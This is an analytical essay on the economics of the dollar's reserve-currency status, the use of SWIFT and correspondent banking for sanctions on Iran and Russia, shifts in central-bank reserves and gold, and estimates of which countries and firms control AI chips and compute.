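Pricing trade in dollars, or dollar invoicing, matters mostly because it encourages more dollar pricing and dollar borrowing. Suppose a Korean manufacturer pays the equivalent of 60 for imported parts priced in dollars and sells the product abroad for 100. If it sets its price in won and the dollar rises by 10 per cent, its costs rise to 66 and its margin falls from 40 to 34. If it sets its price in dollars, revenue and costs rise together. So firms that buy in dollars prefer to sell in dollars, which gives their customers the same reason to do so. A firm with dollar revenue can then borrow safely in dollars. Its bank needs dollars to lend, and the country's central bank needs dollar reserves in case that bank runs short. This fits Goldberg and Hannaoui's finding that recent shifts in central banks' preference for the dollar depend mainly on how much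 a country trades with the United States and how much of its debt is in dollars.

The dollar also attracts users because its markets are deep. Someone who wants to change Chilean pesos into Thai baht may find few people offering that trade, but many who will swap pesos for dollars and dollars for baht. Each extra user makes trading in dollars a little cheaper for everyone else.

The same depth makes it easier to do without the dollar in a single transaction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Petrodollars* points out that a buyer can pay for dollar-priced oil in euros, because exchanging the two currencies is cheap. It also attributes far more of the world's supply of dollars to Asian manufacturers' surpluses than to oil exporters' savings. The essay in Historical Materialism argues the opposite, that oil pricing does much to keep the dollar dominant. The low cost of exchange counts against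 that view, because if pricing one commodity in dollars kept the currency dominant, buyers should at least find it hard to pay in another.

Users also need somewhere safe to keep the dollars they are not spending. A central bank facing a crisis wants an asset it can sell in minutes without moving the price, and few governments issue enough debt for that. Wenxin Du and other economists study what investors pay for this convenience. According to Coppola, Krishnamurthy and Xu, the reserve currency has historically been that of the country with the largest supply of safe, easily sold government assets. Chen and colleagues (2025) link the shifts from the Dutch florin to sterling, and from sterling to the dollar, to times when investors began to doubt the safety of the incumbent's government assets.

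### What the privilege is worth

In the 1960s, Giscard d'Estaing complained that the dollar's international role was unfair. France had to earn foreign currency to pay its foreign bills, while the United States could pay in money it issued. Americans could buy French companies with dollars, and the French central bank would then lend those dollars back to the United States at low interest.

The economists Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Hélène Rey estimated in 2007 that between 1952 and 2004 Americans earned about two percentage points a year more on their foreign assets than foreigners earned on their assets in the United States. Stephanie Curcuru, Tomas Dvorak and Francis Warnock replied in 2008 that much of this gap came from inconsistent data. Statisticians had revised the figures for holdings and for purchases separately, so mismatches between them looked like profits. With consistent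 data, the gap for shares and bonds was close to zero.

Even a real gap would partly be a reward for risk. Americans hold many foreign shares and businesses, while foreigners hold a lot of safe American debt. In a crisis the shares fall, and the dollar usually rises as investors look for safety, which makes foreign assets worth even less in dollars. Gourinchas and Rey, with Nicolas Govillot, later estimated that such losses reached nearly a fifth of US GDP in the 2007–09 financial crisis. They describe the United States as the world's insurer, which collects premiums in most years and pays out in bad ones, and they call these payouts its "exorbitant duty".

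Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Dollar Erosion*, avoid the question of risky assets by measuring only what foreigners give up to hold safe dollar assets. These include government debt, short-term company debt and bank deposits. At the end of 2016 such assets came to 150 per cent of US GDP, and foreigners held 30 per cent of them. If foreigners accept 2 per cent a year less than they could earn on other safe assets, the gain to the United States is

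150% × 30% × 2% = 0.9% of GDP a year

or about 270 billion dollars in an economy of 30 trillion.

The 2 per cent is by far the shakiest of these numbers. The directly observable gap, between the yield on a one-year Treasury bill and that on other rich countries' debt after conversion into dollars, averaged only 0.22 per cent between 1988 and 2017. But a German bond that pays out in dollars already has much of what investors want from a dollar asset, so this gap understates what they pay. In earlier work, Jiang, Krishnamurthy and Lustig used a model to infer the rest from movements in exchange rates and arrived at 2 per cent. Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo got 1.41 per cent by another method. The privilege is worth 0.6 per cent of GDP with their figure and 0.1 per cent with the observed gap alone.

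Jiang and colleagues then ask what would happen if foreigners no longer had any special demand for safe dollar assets. Americans would lose the yearly income and spend less, mostly on American goods. Foreigners would have to buy what Americans no longer bought, so the dollar would fall until they did. Meanwhile foreigners would no longer want bonds worth about half of US GDP, and American investors would hold them only at a higher interest rate. The loss of wealth is the value today of all the income forgone, which grows along with the economy:

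loss = yearly income ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With historical rates, the denominator is 4.68 − 2.95 = 1.73 per cent, so an income of 0.9 per cent of GDP is worth 52 per cent of GDP. With forward-looking rates as of 2025, the denominator is 0.97 per cent and the same income is worth 93 per cent of GDP.

The May 2026 version of Jiang and colleagues' paper also counts high-quality corporate bonds, which raises the amount it counts as held abroad. The table compares the two versions. The $18 trillion figure comes from *Valuing the Dollar's Reserve Currency Status* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

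| Estimate | January 2026 version | Later 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe dollar assets held abroad | 45% of GDP | 52% of GDP |
| Yearly gain to the United States | 0.9% of GDP | 1.05% of GDP |
| Fall in the dollar's real value if the status is lost | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Rise in US real interest rates | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Loss of wealth, historical rates | $15 trillion | $18 trillion |
| Loss of wealth, forward-looking rates | $29 trillion | $33 trillion |

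Changing the assumptions about trade barely affects the interest-rate estimate, but it changes the estimated fall in the dollar much more. The fall shrinks to 5.1 per cent if Americans switch more readily between home and foreign goods, and grows to at least 17 per cent if trade makes up a smaller part of what people consume. The figures in trillions depend heavily on the gap between two uncertain rates, so the yearly figure of about 1 per cent of GDP is more useful. All of these estimates compare one settled state of the world with another, leaving out the transition, and are based on the assumption that no other currency gains the demand that the dollar loses.

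### Who bears the cost of issuing the world's currency

American consumers and borrowers benefit from the dollar's role, while exporters bear part of the cost. In the model, the yearly income from abroad pays for a trade deficit of the same size. Without reserve status, exports of finished goods would rise from 4.4 to 5.1 per cent of GDP, while imports would fall from 5.4 to 5.1.

Several officials close to President Trump have made a version of this argument, and want other countries to pay for the burden (Axios' *Trump's fraying global ties put the dollar's reserve status at risk* (2025)). Stephen Miran, as chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, suggested charging foreigners a fee on their Treasury holdings. Jiang and colleagues' estimates partly support the officials' argument, since they imply that reserve demand keeps the dollar too high for exporters. But the resulting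 deficit is only about 1 per cent of GDP, and ending it would raise interest rates for American borrowers. A fee would also reduce the return on assets that foreigners hold for safety.

Cheap borrowing also does harm that takes longer to appear. Financial History (2025) argues that foreign money can inflate asset prices and feed financial bubbles, and that it lets politicians put off hard decisions about taxes and spending. It is hard to tell how much of America's debt results from this, since countries without a reserve currency also borrow heavily.

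### The shrinking premium on Treasuries

The 0.9 per cent figure combines holdings from 2016 with a premium estimated from data ending in 2017, and investors have since become less willing to pay extra for US government debt. Foreigners' share of that debt fell from about 45 per cent in the mid-2010s to about 30 per cent in 2025, while their share of private safe dollar assets, such as bank deposits, hardly changed.

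In *Decoupling Dollar and Treasury Privilege*, Du, Keerati and Schreger (2026) separate what investors pay for the dollar from what they pay for US government debt. To measure the premium on the debt, they take another government's bond, adjust its yield for the cost of converting its payments into dollars at an exchange rate fixed in advance, and compare the result with the yield on a Treasury. If the Treasury yields less, investors are paying extra for it. To measure the premium on the dollar, they make the same comparison using low-risk bank rates instead of government bond yields.

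The premiums on Treasuries and on the dollar have diverged. NBER's summary, *Convenience Yields* (2026), reports that the premium on five-year Treasuries relative to other rich countries' debt has been negative since 2012. It averaged −0.07 percentage points until 2020 and −0.26 points from 2021, so investors now want extra yield to hold a Treasury. The premium on short-term Treasuries has been negative since 2023. The premium on the dollar, by contrast, averaged about +0.20 points from 2021 to 2025.

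Du and colleagues think the Treasury premium has fallen mainly because the United States has issued so much debt. Over 2000–24, a 10 per cent rise in the ratio of US debt to GDP went with a fall of roughly 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points in the premium. When President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, the premium fell most against countries with little debt, such as Germany and Sweden, and barely moved against heavily indebted Britain and Japan.

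This looks like the Triffin dilemma without gold convertibility. The world wants safe American debt, but the debt becomes less special as its supply grows. In Jiang and colleagues' January model, if US debt doubled, foreigners would hold safe dollar assets worth 90 per cent of GDP, but the premium would drop from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The yearly gain from the privilege would therefore fall from 0.9 per cent of GDP to 0.54 per cent.

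Jiang and colleagues read the recent evidence more pessimistically than Du and colleagues do, and see the dollar itself losing ground. Investors bought dollars in the crises of 2008 and 2020, but after the tariff announcement in April 2025 the dollar fell 6.5 per cent against the euro in three weeks. It fell even though American interest rates rose relative to German ones, which would normally push it up. Jiang and colleagues also find that the premium on short-term dollar assets over euro assets was close to zero by the end of 2025. This is compatible with the positive average that Du and colleagues report, because it covers one currency at the end of the period, and the premium fell less against other currencies.

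Central banks' own holdings have changed only slowly. The dollar's share of their currency reserves was 56.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1994, according to *Status of the US Dollar as Global Reserve Currency* (Richter, 2025). Brookings sees very little sign in such data that reserve managers are leaving the dollar. More of the evidence so far fits Du and colleagues' reading that the United States is losing the profit from issuing the world's safest debt, while most dollar users keep using the currency. If investors come to fear sanctions on their own holdings, though, the profit and the use of dollars could shrink together.

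### How far one history can be generalised

The interwar years show that two reserve currencies can coexist and that a currency can regain the lead after losing it, but a single case can't show how often either happens or which cause mattered most. Between 1914 and 1945, the United States gained a central bank that supported the dollar's use, Britain fought two ruinous wars, and both countries devalued. We have no comparable case in which only one of these happened, so we can't separate their effects on the dollar's rise. Adding the florin and sterling as cases helps only a little, because each handover shaped the next.

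The record is also mixed on how fast a dominant currency can fall. "Losing reserve currency status is not like a bank run," Krishnamurthy told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The dollar's decline after 1977 supports this, since it took fourteen years to lose nearly half its share. But after 1931, central banks cut their holdings of foreign currency very quickly, without waiting for a better currency, since they had gold to go back to. How quickly users can leave a dominant supplier may depend less on its size than on whether they have kept an older alternative that still works.

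The dollar's history offers almost no evidence about loss of skill, because the staff of a central bank that has held only dollars for thirty years still know how to buy euros or gold, and could do so tomorrow.

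## Case histories of financial networks used for coercion

### How a payment crosses a border

A company that owes dollars to a foreign supplier depends on a chain of banks to make the payment. The Bank of England's *Cross-border payments* explains that currencies are closed systems, so the money does not travel abroad. Banks in different countries hold accounts with one another, and they make the payment through a series of changes to those accounts.

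Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Vietnamese exporter one million dollars. The importer's bank in Turkey and the exporter's bank in Vietnam each keep a dollar account at a different bank in New York. Banks that hold accounts and make payments for foreign banks are called correspondent banks. The Turkish bank sends its correspondent a message asking it to pay. The correspondent deducts a million dollars from the Turkish bank's account and sends it through the American payment system to the Vietnamese bank's correspondent, so the dollars move only between American banks. The second correspondent then credits the Vietnamese bank, which credits the exporter.

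Banks usually send payment instructions through SWIFT, which holds no money. SWIFT can see who is paying whom and can refuse to carry a bank's messages. Correspondent banks have more power because they hold the money. When the US Treasury orders a correspondent to block a payment, the correspondent freezes the funds, so the payer loses the money and the payee never gets it. A bank cut off from SWIFT can still send instructions by email or another slow route, but a bank that loses its New York correspondent has to find another bank willing to pay dollars on its behalf.

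Banks founded SWIFT partly to avoid depending on a competitor's network. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, describe how Citibank tried in the 1970s to make its partner banks adopt its own messaging system. European banks feared an American monopoly, and 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. By 2020 it connected more than 11,000 institutions. Banks can no longer go back to telex, the teleprinter service they used before SWIFT, because most countries have shut it down.

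### American access to SWIFT data after 2001

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, legally binding demands for records. Farrell and Newman point out that SWIFT found these hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury didn't need any other company or government to cooperate. At first SWIFT secretly handed over every message from a given period, but later subpoenas were narrower.

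American newspapers exposed the programme in 2006, and European authorities objected that it might break their privacy laws. SWIFT then rearranged its data centres so that most countries' messages no longer passed through the United States. But the EU soon agreed to let the Treasury have European data. Under an agreement in force since August 2010, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request before SWIFT sends any data.

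The Treasury made an average of 828 searches a month between December 2018 and November 2021, according to the European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). These searches produced 1,631 leads a month, almost half of which went to European authorities. The Commission says some of the leads helped advance investigations into attacks in Europe. The programme therefore seems to have at least partly met its aim of tracing terrorists' money, although we cannot tell from the number of leads how many plots investigators would have missed without it.

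Banks kept using SWIFT even though the US Treasury was reading their messages. SWIFT carried about 6.5 billion messages in 2016 and more than 9.5 billion in 2020. Most banks suffered no noticeable loss from the surveillance, so they had little reason to pay for an alternative.

### Iran's exclusion in 2012

In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme. On 2 February the US Senate Banking Committee approved wording that would have let the government penalise SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. But the order SWIFT obeyed came from the EU, whose member states on 15 March banned companies like SWIFT from carrying messages for Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned. As a Belgian company, SWIFT had to comply, and it cut off about 30 banks two days later. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) quotes its chief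 executive calling this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

Iran's economy suffered badly, but it is hard to say how much of the damage came from losing SWIFT, because in 2012 the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's imports shrank by about 15 per cent a year on average between 2012 and 2015, according to the World Bank, then grew again after the sanctions eased. *On the Effects of Sanctions on Trade and Welfare* compares countries' actual trade with a statistical model's predictions. It finds that sanctions on Iran had significant but very uneven effects, though it does not separate out the effect of the SWIFT ban.

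The SWIFT ban on Iranian banks is the clearest case of financial coercion helping to achieve its stated aim. Iran's foreign minister made lifting the ban a priority in the nuclear talks, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. SWIFT reconnected Iranian banks in 2016. The ban was useful in the negotiations partly because Europe and the United States were both prepared to end it.

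### The renewed sanctions of 2018 and INSTEX

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement. His administration gave SWIFT six months to cut off the Iranian banks again or face American sanctions itself. The EU still supported the agreement, and this time no European law required SWIFT to act. SWIFT disconnected the banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

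Farrell and Newman suggested that the United States might have struggled to compel SWIFT to comply in 2012 if Europe had firmly opposed it. The events of 2018 suggest that a hub's location can matter less than what its owners stand to lose. SWIFT belongs to its member banks, and few large banks can do without access to dollars.

France, Germany and Britain responded in 2019 by setting up INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without moving money into or out of Iran. Suppose a French firm sells Iran medical equipment worth 10 million euros, and a German firm buys Iranian pistachios for the same amount. INSTEX would have the German buyer pay the French seller, and a partner organisation in Iran would have the equipment's buyer pay the pistachio grower. Banks would need to make a payment between Europe and Iran only if one side bought more than the other.

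INSTEX, the European channel for trade with Iran, was technically sound, but hardly anyone used it. It covered only humanitarian goods. Its only transaction, for medical equipment, took place in March 2020, more than a year after its launch, and its owners wound it up in 2023. INSTEX could keep payments out of SWIFT but could not protect the companies involved from American penalties. A European manufacturer selling to both Iran and the United States would usually be hurt far more by losing its American customers than its Iranian ones.

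The sanctions did great economic damage. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under a million by the end of 2019. But the Trump administration wanted a stricter nuclear agreement, and Iran instead began to exceed the limits in the old one.

### Russia's reserves and banks in 2022

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies banned transactions with Russia's central bank, the Bank of Russia. This froze about $300 billion, roughly half its reserves. A central bank's foreign reserves are mostly claims on institutions in other countries, such as bank deposits or bonds held in a securities depository. The Bank of Russia still owned the frozen assets but could no longer sell or move them. The United States had used asset freezes before, including against North Korea in the 1950s, but this one was unusually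 large and targeted a member of the Group of Twenty leading economies.

Most of the frozen Russian assets were at Euroclear, a depository in Belgium, so the United States could not have frozen them alone. Russia had prepared for US sanctions by reducing its dollar reserves. The Bank of Russia reported that dollars made up only about a tenth of its reserves at the start of 2022, and euros about a third. The euros gave it no protection once European governments joined the freeze. It could still use its renminbi and its gold, which it stored in Russia.

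The rouble lost about a third of its value within weeks. The Bank of Russia raised its main interest rate to 20 per cent and limited how much money people could take abroad, while oil and gas exports kept bringing in foreign currency. By the end of April the rouble was back to about its pre-war level.

The SWIFT ban was partial. On the EU's orders, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March and three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest. European governments exempted Gazprombank, through which their companies paid for Russian gas.

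Preliminary estimates from trade data suggest that the first round of disconnections cut EU exports to Russia by 24 per cent, beyond the effect of export controls. Western banks also chose to leave Russia, and their withdrawal was associated with a fall of 49 per cent in Russia's imports from Western countries and 22.5 per cent in its exports to them. Russia's trade with other countries fell much less. These estimates are uncertain because many other things happened in the same months, but they suggest that private decisions to withdraw can do more damage than the legal ban.

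If the measures were meant to stop the invasion, they failed, since Russia was still fighting more than three years later. Western governments also said they wanted to make the war harder to pay for. The frozen reserves and lost imports clearly did Russia some harm, but nobody can observe how it would have fought without the measures.

### Russian and Chinese alternatives to SWIFT

Russia began building its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, after the European Parliament urged governments to cut the country off from SWIFT. SWIFT publishes its message formats, so Russia could copy them. By 2021 SPFS carried about a fifth of transfers within Russia. Getting foreign banks to join was much harder. More than 400 banks were using it by early 2022, but most were in Russia or other former Soviet republics, and only one Chinese bank had joined.

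China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, is more ambitious because it also moves money between banks, in renminbi. Accounts of its origins differ. According to IESE Insight, China created it in 2012, soon after the Iranian ban, and launched it in 2015. Cipriani and colleagues stress China's wish to see more countries trade and invest in renminbi, which it would have had even without sanctions. Both this wish and concern about sanctions could have played a part.

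CIPS grew from 195 participants at its launch to 1,280 in January 2022, and it handled about 80 trillion yuan, or 12.7 trillion dollars, in 2021. By 2024 the yearly total had more than doubled. But Cipriani and colleagues put its 2021 payment volume at about 0.3 per cent of SWIFT's, and most CIPS transactions still relied on SWIFT for messaging. CIPS cannot supply dollars to a bank that has lost its American correspondent, so it helps only when the other party will accept renminbi.

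The United States can put pressure on the banks at either end of a payment even when the payment bypasses SWIFT. In December 2023 it threatened to cut foreign banks off from their American correspondent banks if they handled payments for Russia's war industries. During 2024 several Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments, including some in renminbi. These banks had a working alternative to SWIFT, but they still needed access to dollars for their other customers.

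If Clayton and colleagues' uncertain estimate is right, Russia reduced its exposure to Western finance over these years. The cases of Russia and Iran suggest that coercion gives its targets a strong reason to leave a financial network, but gives most other users a much weaker one. A bank in Brazil or Indonesia that expects no sanctions would have to pay to switch now for protection it may never need.

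### Gold and the dollar's share of reserves

Some central banks are more cautious. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade, according to the World Gold Council, an industry body. No foreign government can freeze gold that a country holds in its own vaults. La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026) reports that in a recent survey, only 5 per cent of reserve managers were considering adding dollars, compared with 16 per cent for euros and 32 per cent for gold.

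Some evidence suggests that sanctions contribute to the demand for gold. Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found in 2023 that central banks tended to hold a larger share of their reserves in gold when countries that issue the main reserve currencies had imposed financial sanctions on them. The link seemed stronger when several of these countries imposed sanctions together, which makes sense because a country facing only American sanctions can move into euros. The economists also found that central banks buy gold when markets are volatile or other assets pay little, so sanctions explain only part of the buying.

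The International Monetary Fund (IMF) leaves gold out when it calculates the dollar's share of currency reserves, so the fall in that share is a separate matter from changes in gold holdings. ProPakistani's *US Dollar’s Share of Global Reserves Falls to 30-Year Low* (2026) puts the share at nearly 71 per cent in 2001. Some accounts start from 72 per cent, and the IMF has since revised its figures back to 2000. EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026) reports that the share had fallen to 56.70 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

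The dollar's share of central bank reserves has not fallen faster since the freeze of Russia's reserves in 2022, as it should have if the freeze had driven central banks away from the dollar. The share fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year from 2001 to the end of 2021, when it was about 59 per cent, and has fallen by about 0.5 points a year since. Starting from 2001 also makes the decline look more dramatic, because the share was close to a peak that year. It was lower in 1991 than it is now, long before anyone cut a country off from SWIFT.

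Central banks have also mostly moved into currencies that offer no protection from the same sanctions. The table uses IMF figures reported by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026).

| Currency | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 57.18% | 56.70% |
| Euro | 20.04% | 20.60% |
| Japanese yen | 5.43% | 4.96% |
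| British pound | 4.41% | 4.57% |
| Canadian dollar | 2.48% | 2.47% |
| Australian dollar | 2.11% | 2.25% |
| Chinese renminbi | 1.98% | 2.11% |
| Swiss franc | 0.24% | 0.27% |
| Others | 6.12% | 6.06% |

Every issuer named in the table except China joined the sanctions on Russia. Their currencies make up about 92 per cent of the total, and a central bank that feared similar sanctions would gain little by swapping one of them for another. An earlier study by Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell found that only a quarter of the shift out of dollars since 1999 had gone into renminbi, and the rest into the currencies of smaller economies, such as Australia, Canada and South Korea.

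Exchange rates also change the dollar's share of reserves, even when nobody buys or sells. If a central bank holds $60 and euros worth $40, and the euro rises by 10 per cent, its dollar share falls from 60 to 57.7 per cent. In the second quarter of 2025, the published share fell by 1.47 percentage points, almost entirely because the dollar fell against other currencies, according to the IMF's *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025). By contrast, the IMF attributed the euro's gain in the second quarter of 2026 mainly to active purchases.

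Sanctions therefore probably explain little of the fall in the dollar's share since 2001, but more of the gold buying since 2022. This conclusion is tentative because none of these studies estimates how much of the fall sanctions caused. Goldberg and Hannaoui also find that a few large holders can dominate the total, so one big country's fear of sanctions could have a large effect even if many small countries are indifferent.

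The reserve figures may also omit dollars that governments now hold elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), by Brad Setser and Alex Etra, argues that governments have moved dollars into state banks and pension funds. China's state banks now hold almost as many foreign assets as its central bank. Such dollars are harder to see in official statistics but still within reach of American sanctions.

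### Chokepoints in other countries' hands

The United States is no longer the only country that can use economic chokepoints to harm others. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay by Farrell and Newman, argues that a "framework deal" between the United States and China that June opened a new period in which the United States, after two decades of using chokepoints against other countries, had to defend itself against theirs.

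That April, China had begun requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Some car plants outside China soon ran short and stopped production. In the deal, China agreed to approve more exports, and the United States agreed to lift some of its own restrictions, including those on chip design software. By Clayton and colleagues' measure, China has little power over the average country, but the measure's categories are so broad that a chokepoint like this one would not show up.

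One negotiation is little evidence for a new age. China's position also has the same weakness as any other chokepoint, because using it encourages the target to develop other sources. Within weeks, the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only working rare earth mine in the United States. But a new mine or magnet factory takes years to build, and China could apply pressure in the meantime.

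### Pressure that leaves no record

The Iranian and Russian cases are well documented because governments issued public orders, but other financial pressure is much harder to trace. Between 1970 and 1973 the United States tried to destabilise Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, without banning any financial transactions. Cipriani and colleagues report that American lenders supplied 78.4 per cent of Chile's short-term commercial credit in 1970 and about 6.6 per cent in 1972. Some lenders may have wanted to please Washington, while others may have feared losing their money under a government that was nationalising American companies.

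SWIFT has also gone further than the law required. In 2017 Belgium told it to stop serving certain North Korean banks under United Nations sanctions. The following week SWIFT disconnected the remaining North Korean banks. It said they no longer met its operating criteria, but did not explain what they had done. SWIFT had earlier refused campaigners' requests to disconnect Myanmar's banks in 2004 and Israel's in 2014. Histories of sanctions rarely mention such refusals.

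Many banks lose access without anyone trying to coerce them. The number of active correspondent banks fell by roughly 22 per cent between 2011 and 2019, even though the value of cross-border payments grew. Checking a foreign bank's transactions for money laundering is expensive, and a correspondent may earn too little from a bank in a small or risky country to justify the expense. If the correspondent ends the relationship, the effect on that bank's customers can be much like that of a mild sanction.

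The most effective threats may leave the least evidence, because a firm that gives in is never cut off. Recorded sanctions therefore overrepresent cases where a threat had already failed, and their success rate probably understates the power behind them. Researchers can also give sanctions too much credit when the target changes course. Apartheid in South Africa ended after years of foreign pressure, but the sanctions of the late 1980s cost the country less than 0.25 per cent of its national income a year, and scholars still disagree about how much they contributed.

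## Measurements of who controls AI chips, data centres and models

Researchers can count the chips, data centres and models that make threats possible, although a successful threat leaves little evidence. These counts vary in quality, and one of the most quoted is based on a small sample.

### Shares at each layer

The tightest monopolies are near the start of the supply chain. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, an undated interactive tool, lists the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90 per cent. The research firm Rhodium Group calculates in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips is more than 11 times the capacity that its main Chinese rivals, Huawei and SMIC, have for slightly older ones.

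Nvidia has over 80 per cent of the accelerator market, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG. That share may not last. *AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 800,000 of Google's own chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

For data centres, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. This is only a rough guide to the cloud market, since Meta, one of the five, has no cloud business. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports which countries the chips end up in. For models, the writer Dror Poleg uses an Epoch database to add up training compute by country, splitting it equally when a model comes from several countries.

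| Layer | Share | Date | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML: only supplier | Undated | MacroPolo, count of suppliers |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC: 90% | Undated | MacroPolo, share of advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung: about 85%; Micron: about 15% | Mid-2026 | Rhodium Group, market share |
| Accelerators | Nvidia: over 80% | February 2026 | MUFG, market share |
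| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI, chip sales divided among buyers |
| Location of AI compute | United States: 72%; China: about 10% | October 2026, for chips since 2022 | Epoch AI, customs records and Chinese production |
| Notable new models | United States: 45; China: 31 | 2025 | Rhodium Group, number released |
| Compute used to train leading models | United States and China: nearly all | August 2026 | Poleg, sum over a database of models |

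The European Union hosts less than 5 per cent of the world's most powerful AI compute. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

### The origin of the 90 per cent figure

The United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China 15 per cent, according to an estimate that Epoch AI published that June. GPU clusters are large groups of linked AI processors. Together, these shares make up the roughly 90 per cent of frontier AI computing power that many accounts of AI and geopolitics attribute to the two countries. The estimate measures where the machines were, but some reports present the figures as measures of control. *Sovereign by necessity* says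 the two countries "control" about 90 per cent, citing an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which cites Epoch's estimate, says only that the computing power is in those countries. MUFG's note also says the United States "controls" 75 per cent.

The estimate comes from a dataset that, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, listed over 500 clusters but covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity in March 2025. Epoch believed the sample was broadly representative, but has since retired it. If the sample covered 15 per cent of capacity, and the United States had 75 per cent of that but only 60 per cent of the rest, the true US share would have been 62 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems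 and China discloses little.

The figure is also old for such a fast-growing industry. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the chips that existed in May 2025 would make up about 15 per cent of today's capacity.

Epoch's newer estimate, based on customs records, puts the two countries' share at 82 per cent. The earlier figure was 90 per cent, but the methods are too different to conclude that the share has fallen. The newer figure is probably more accurate, because customs records are not limited to publicly reported clusters.

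### How researchers count AI chips

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press reports to infer how many each designer has sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts different chips into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Google's seventh-generation chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, based on the number of operations it performs per second.

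Epoch AI next estimates how the chips are divided among buyers, who rarely disclose their purchases. For Microsoft, it starts from analysts' estimates that the company provided about 19 per cent of Nvidia's revenue through 2024. Data centres accounted for about 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was about 21 per cent. Epoch then checks whether Microsoft's total capital spending was large enough to make this plausible, and whether the big buyers' combined share matches what Nvidia tells investors. The published figures are medians from a simulation that allows for error at each step.

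Customs records can reveal chips that company accounts miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. Epoch estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute.

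As a separate check, researchers can use satellite images of buildings, cooling equipment and power connections to estimate how many chips a site could run. But Epoch's database of such sites still covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and the images cannot show who is renting the chips inside.

### Location, ownership and jurisdiction

A data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from another and be subject to the laws of a third. Even within one country, the company that owns a data centre may not be the one that uses it. At a planned expansion of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch lists Oracle as the owner but expects it to lease the cluster to Microsoft, which will rent it to OpenAI. Epoch's ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading AI developers, hardly appear in them.

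The distinction matters more across borders. CNAS lists a $3.54 billion "sovereign" AI cloud in Abu Dhabi that a local government department sponsors. Oracle provides it on more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. A count by location assigns this compute to the United Arab Emirates, but Oracle and Nvidia are American companies, so the United States has legal reach over both. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that this is typical of "sovereign AI" built with American technology, where the local partner sets the rules for using a system but depends on American chips, models and cloud services.

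The US can also keep jurisdiction over a chip after its sale. Under US pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 for shipments of American AI chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities stopped servers falsely declared as electrical components.

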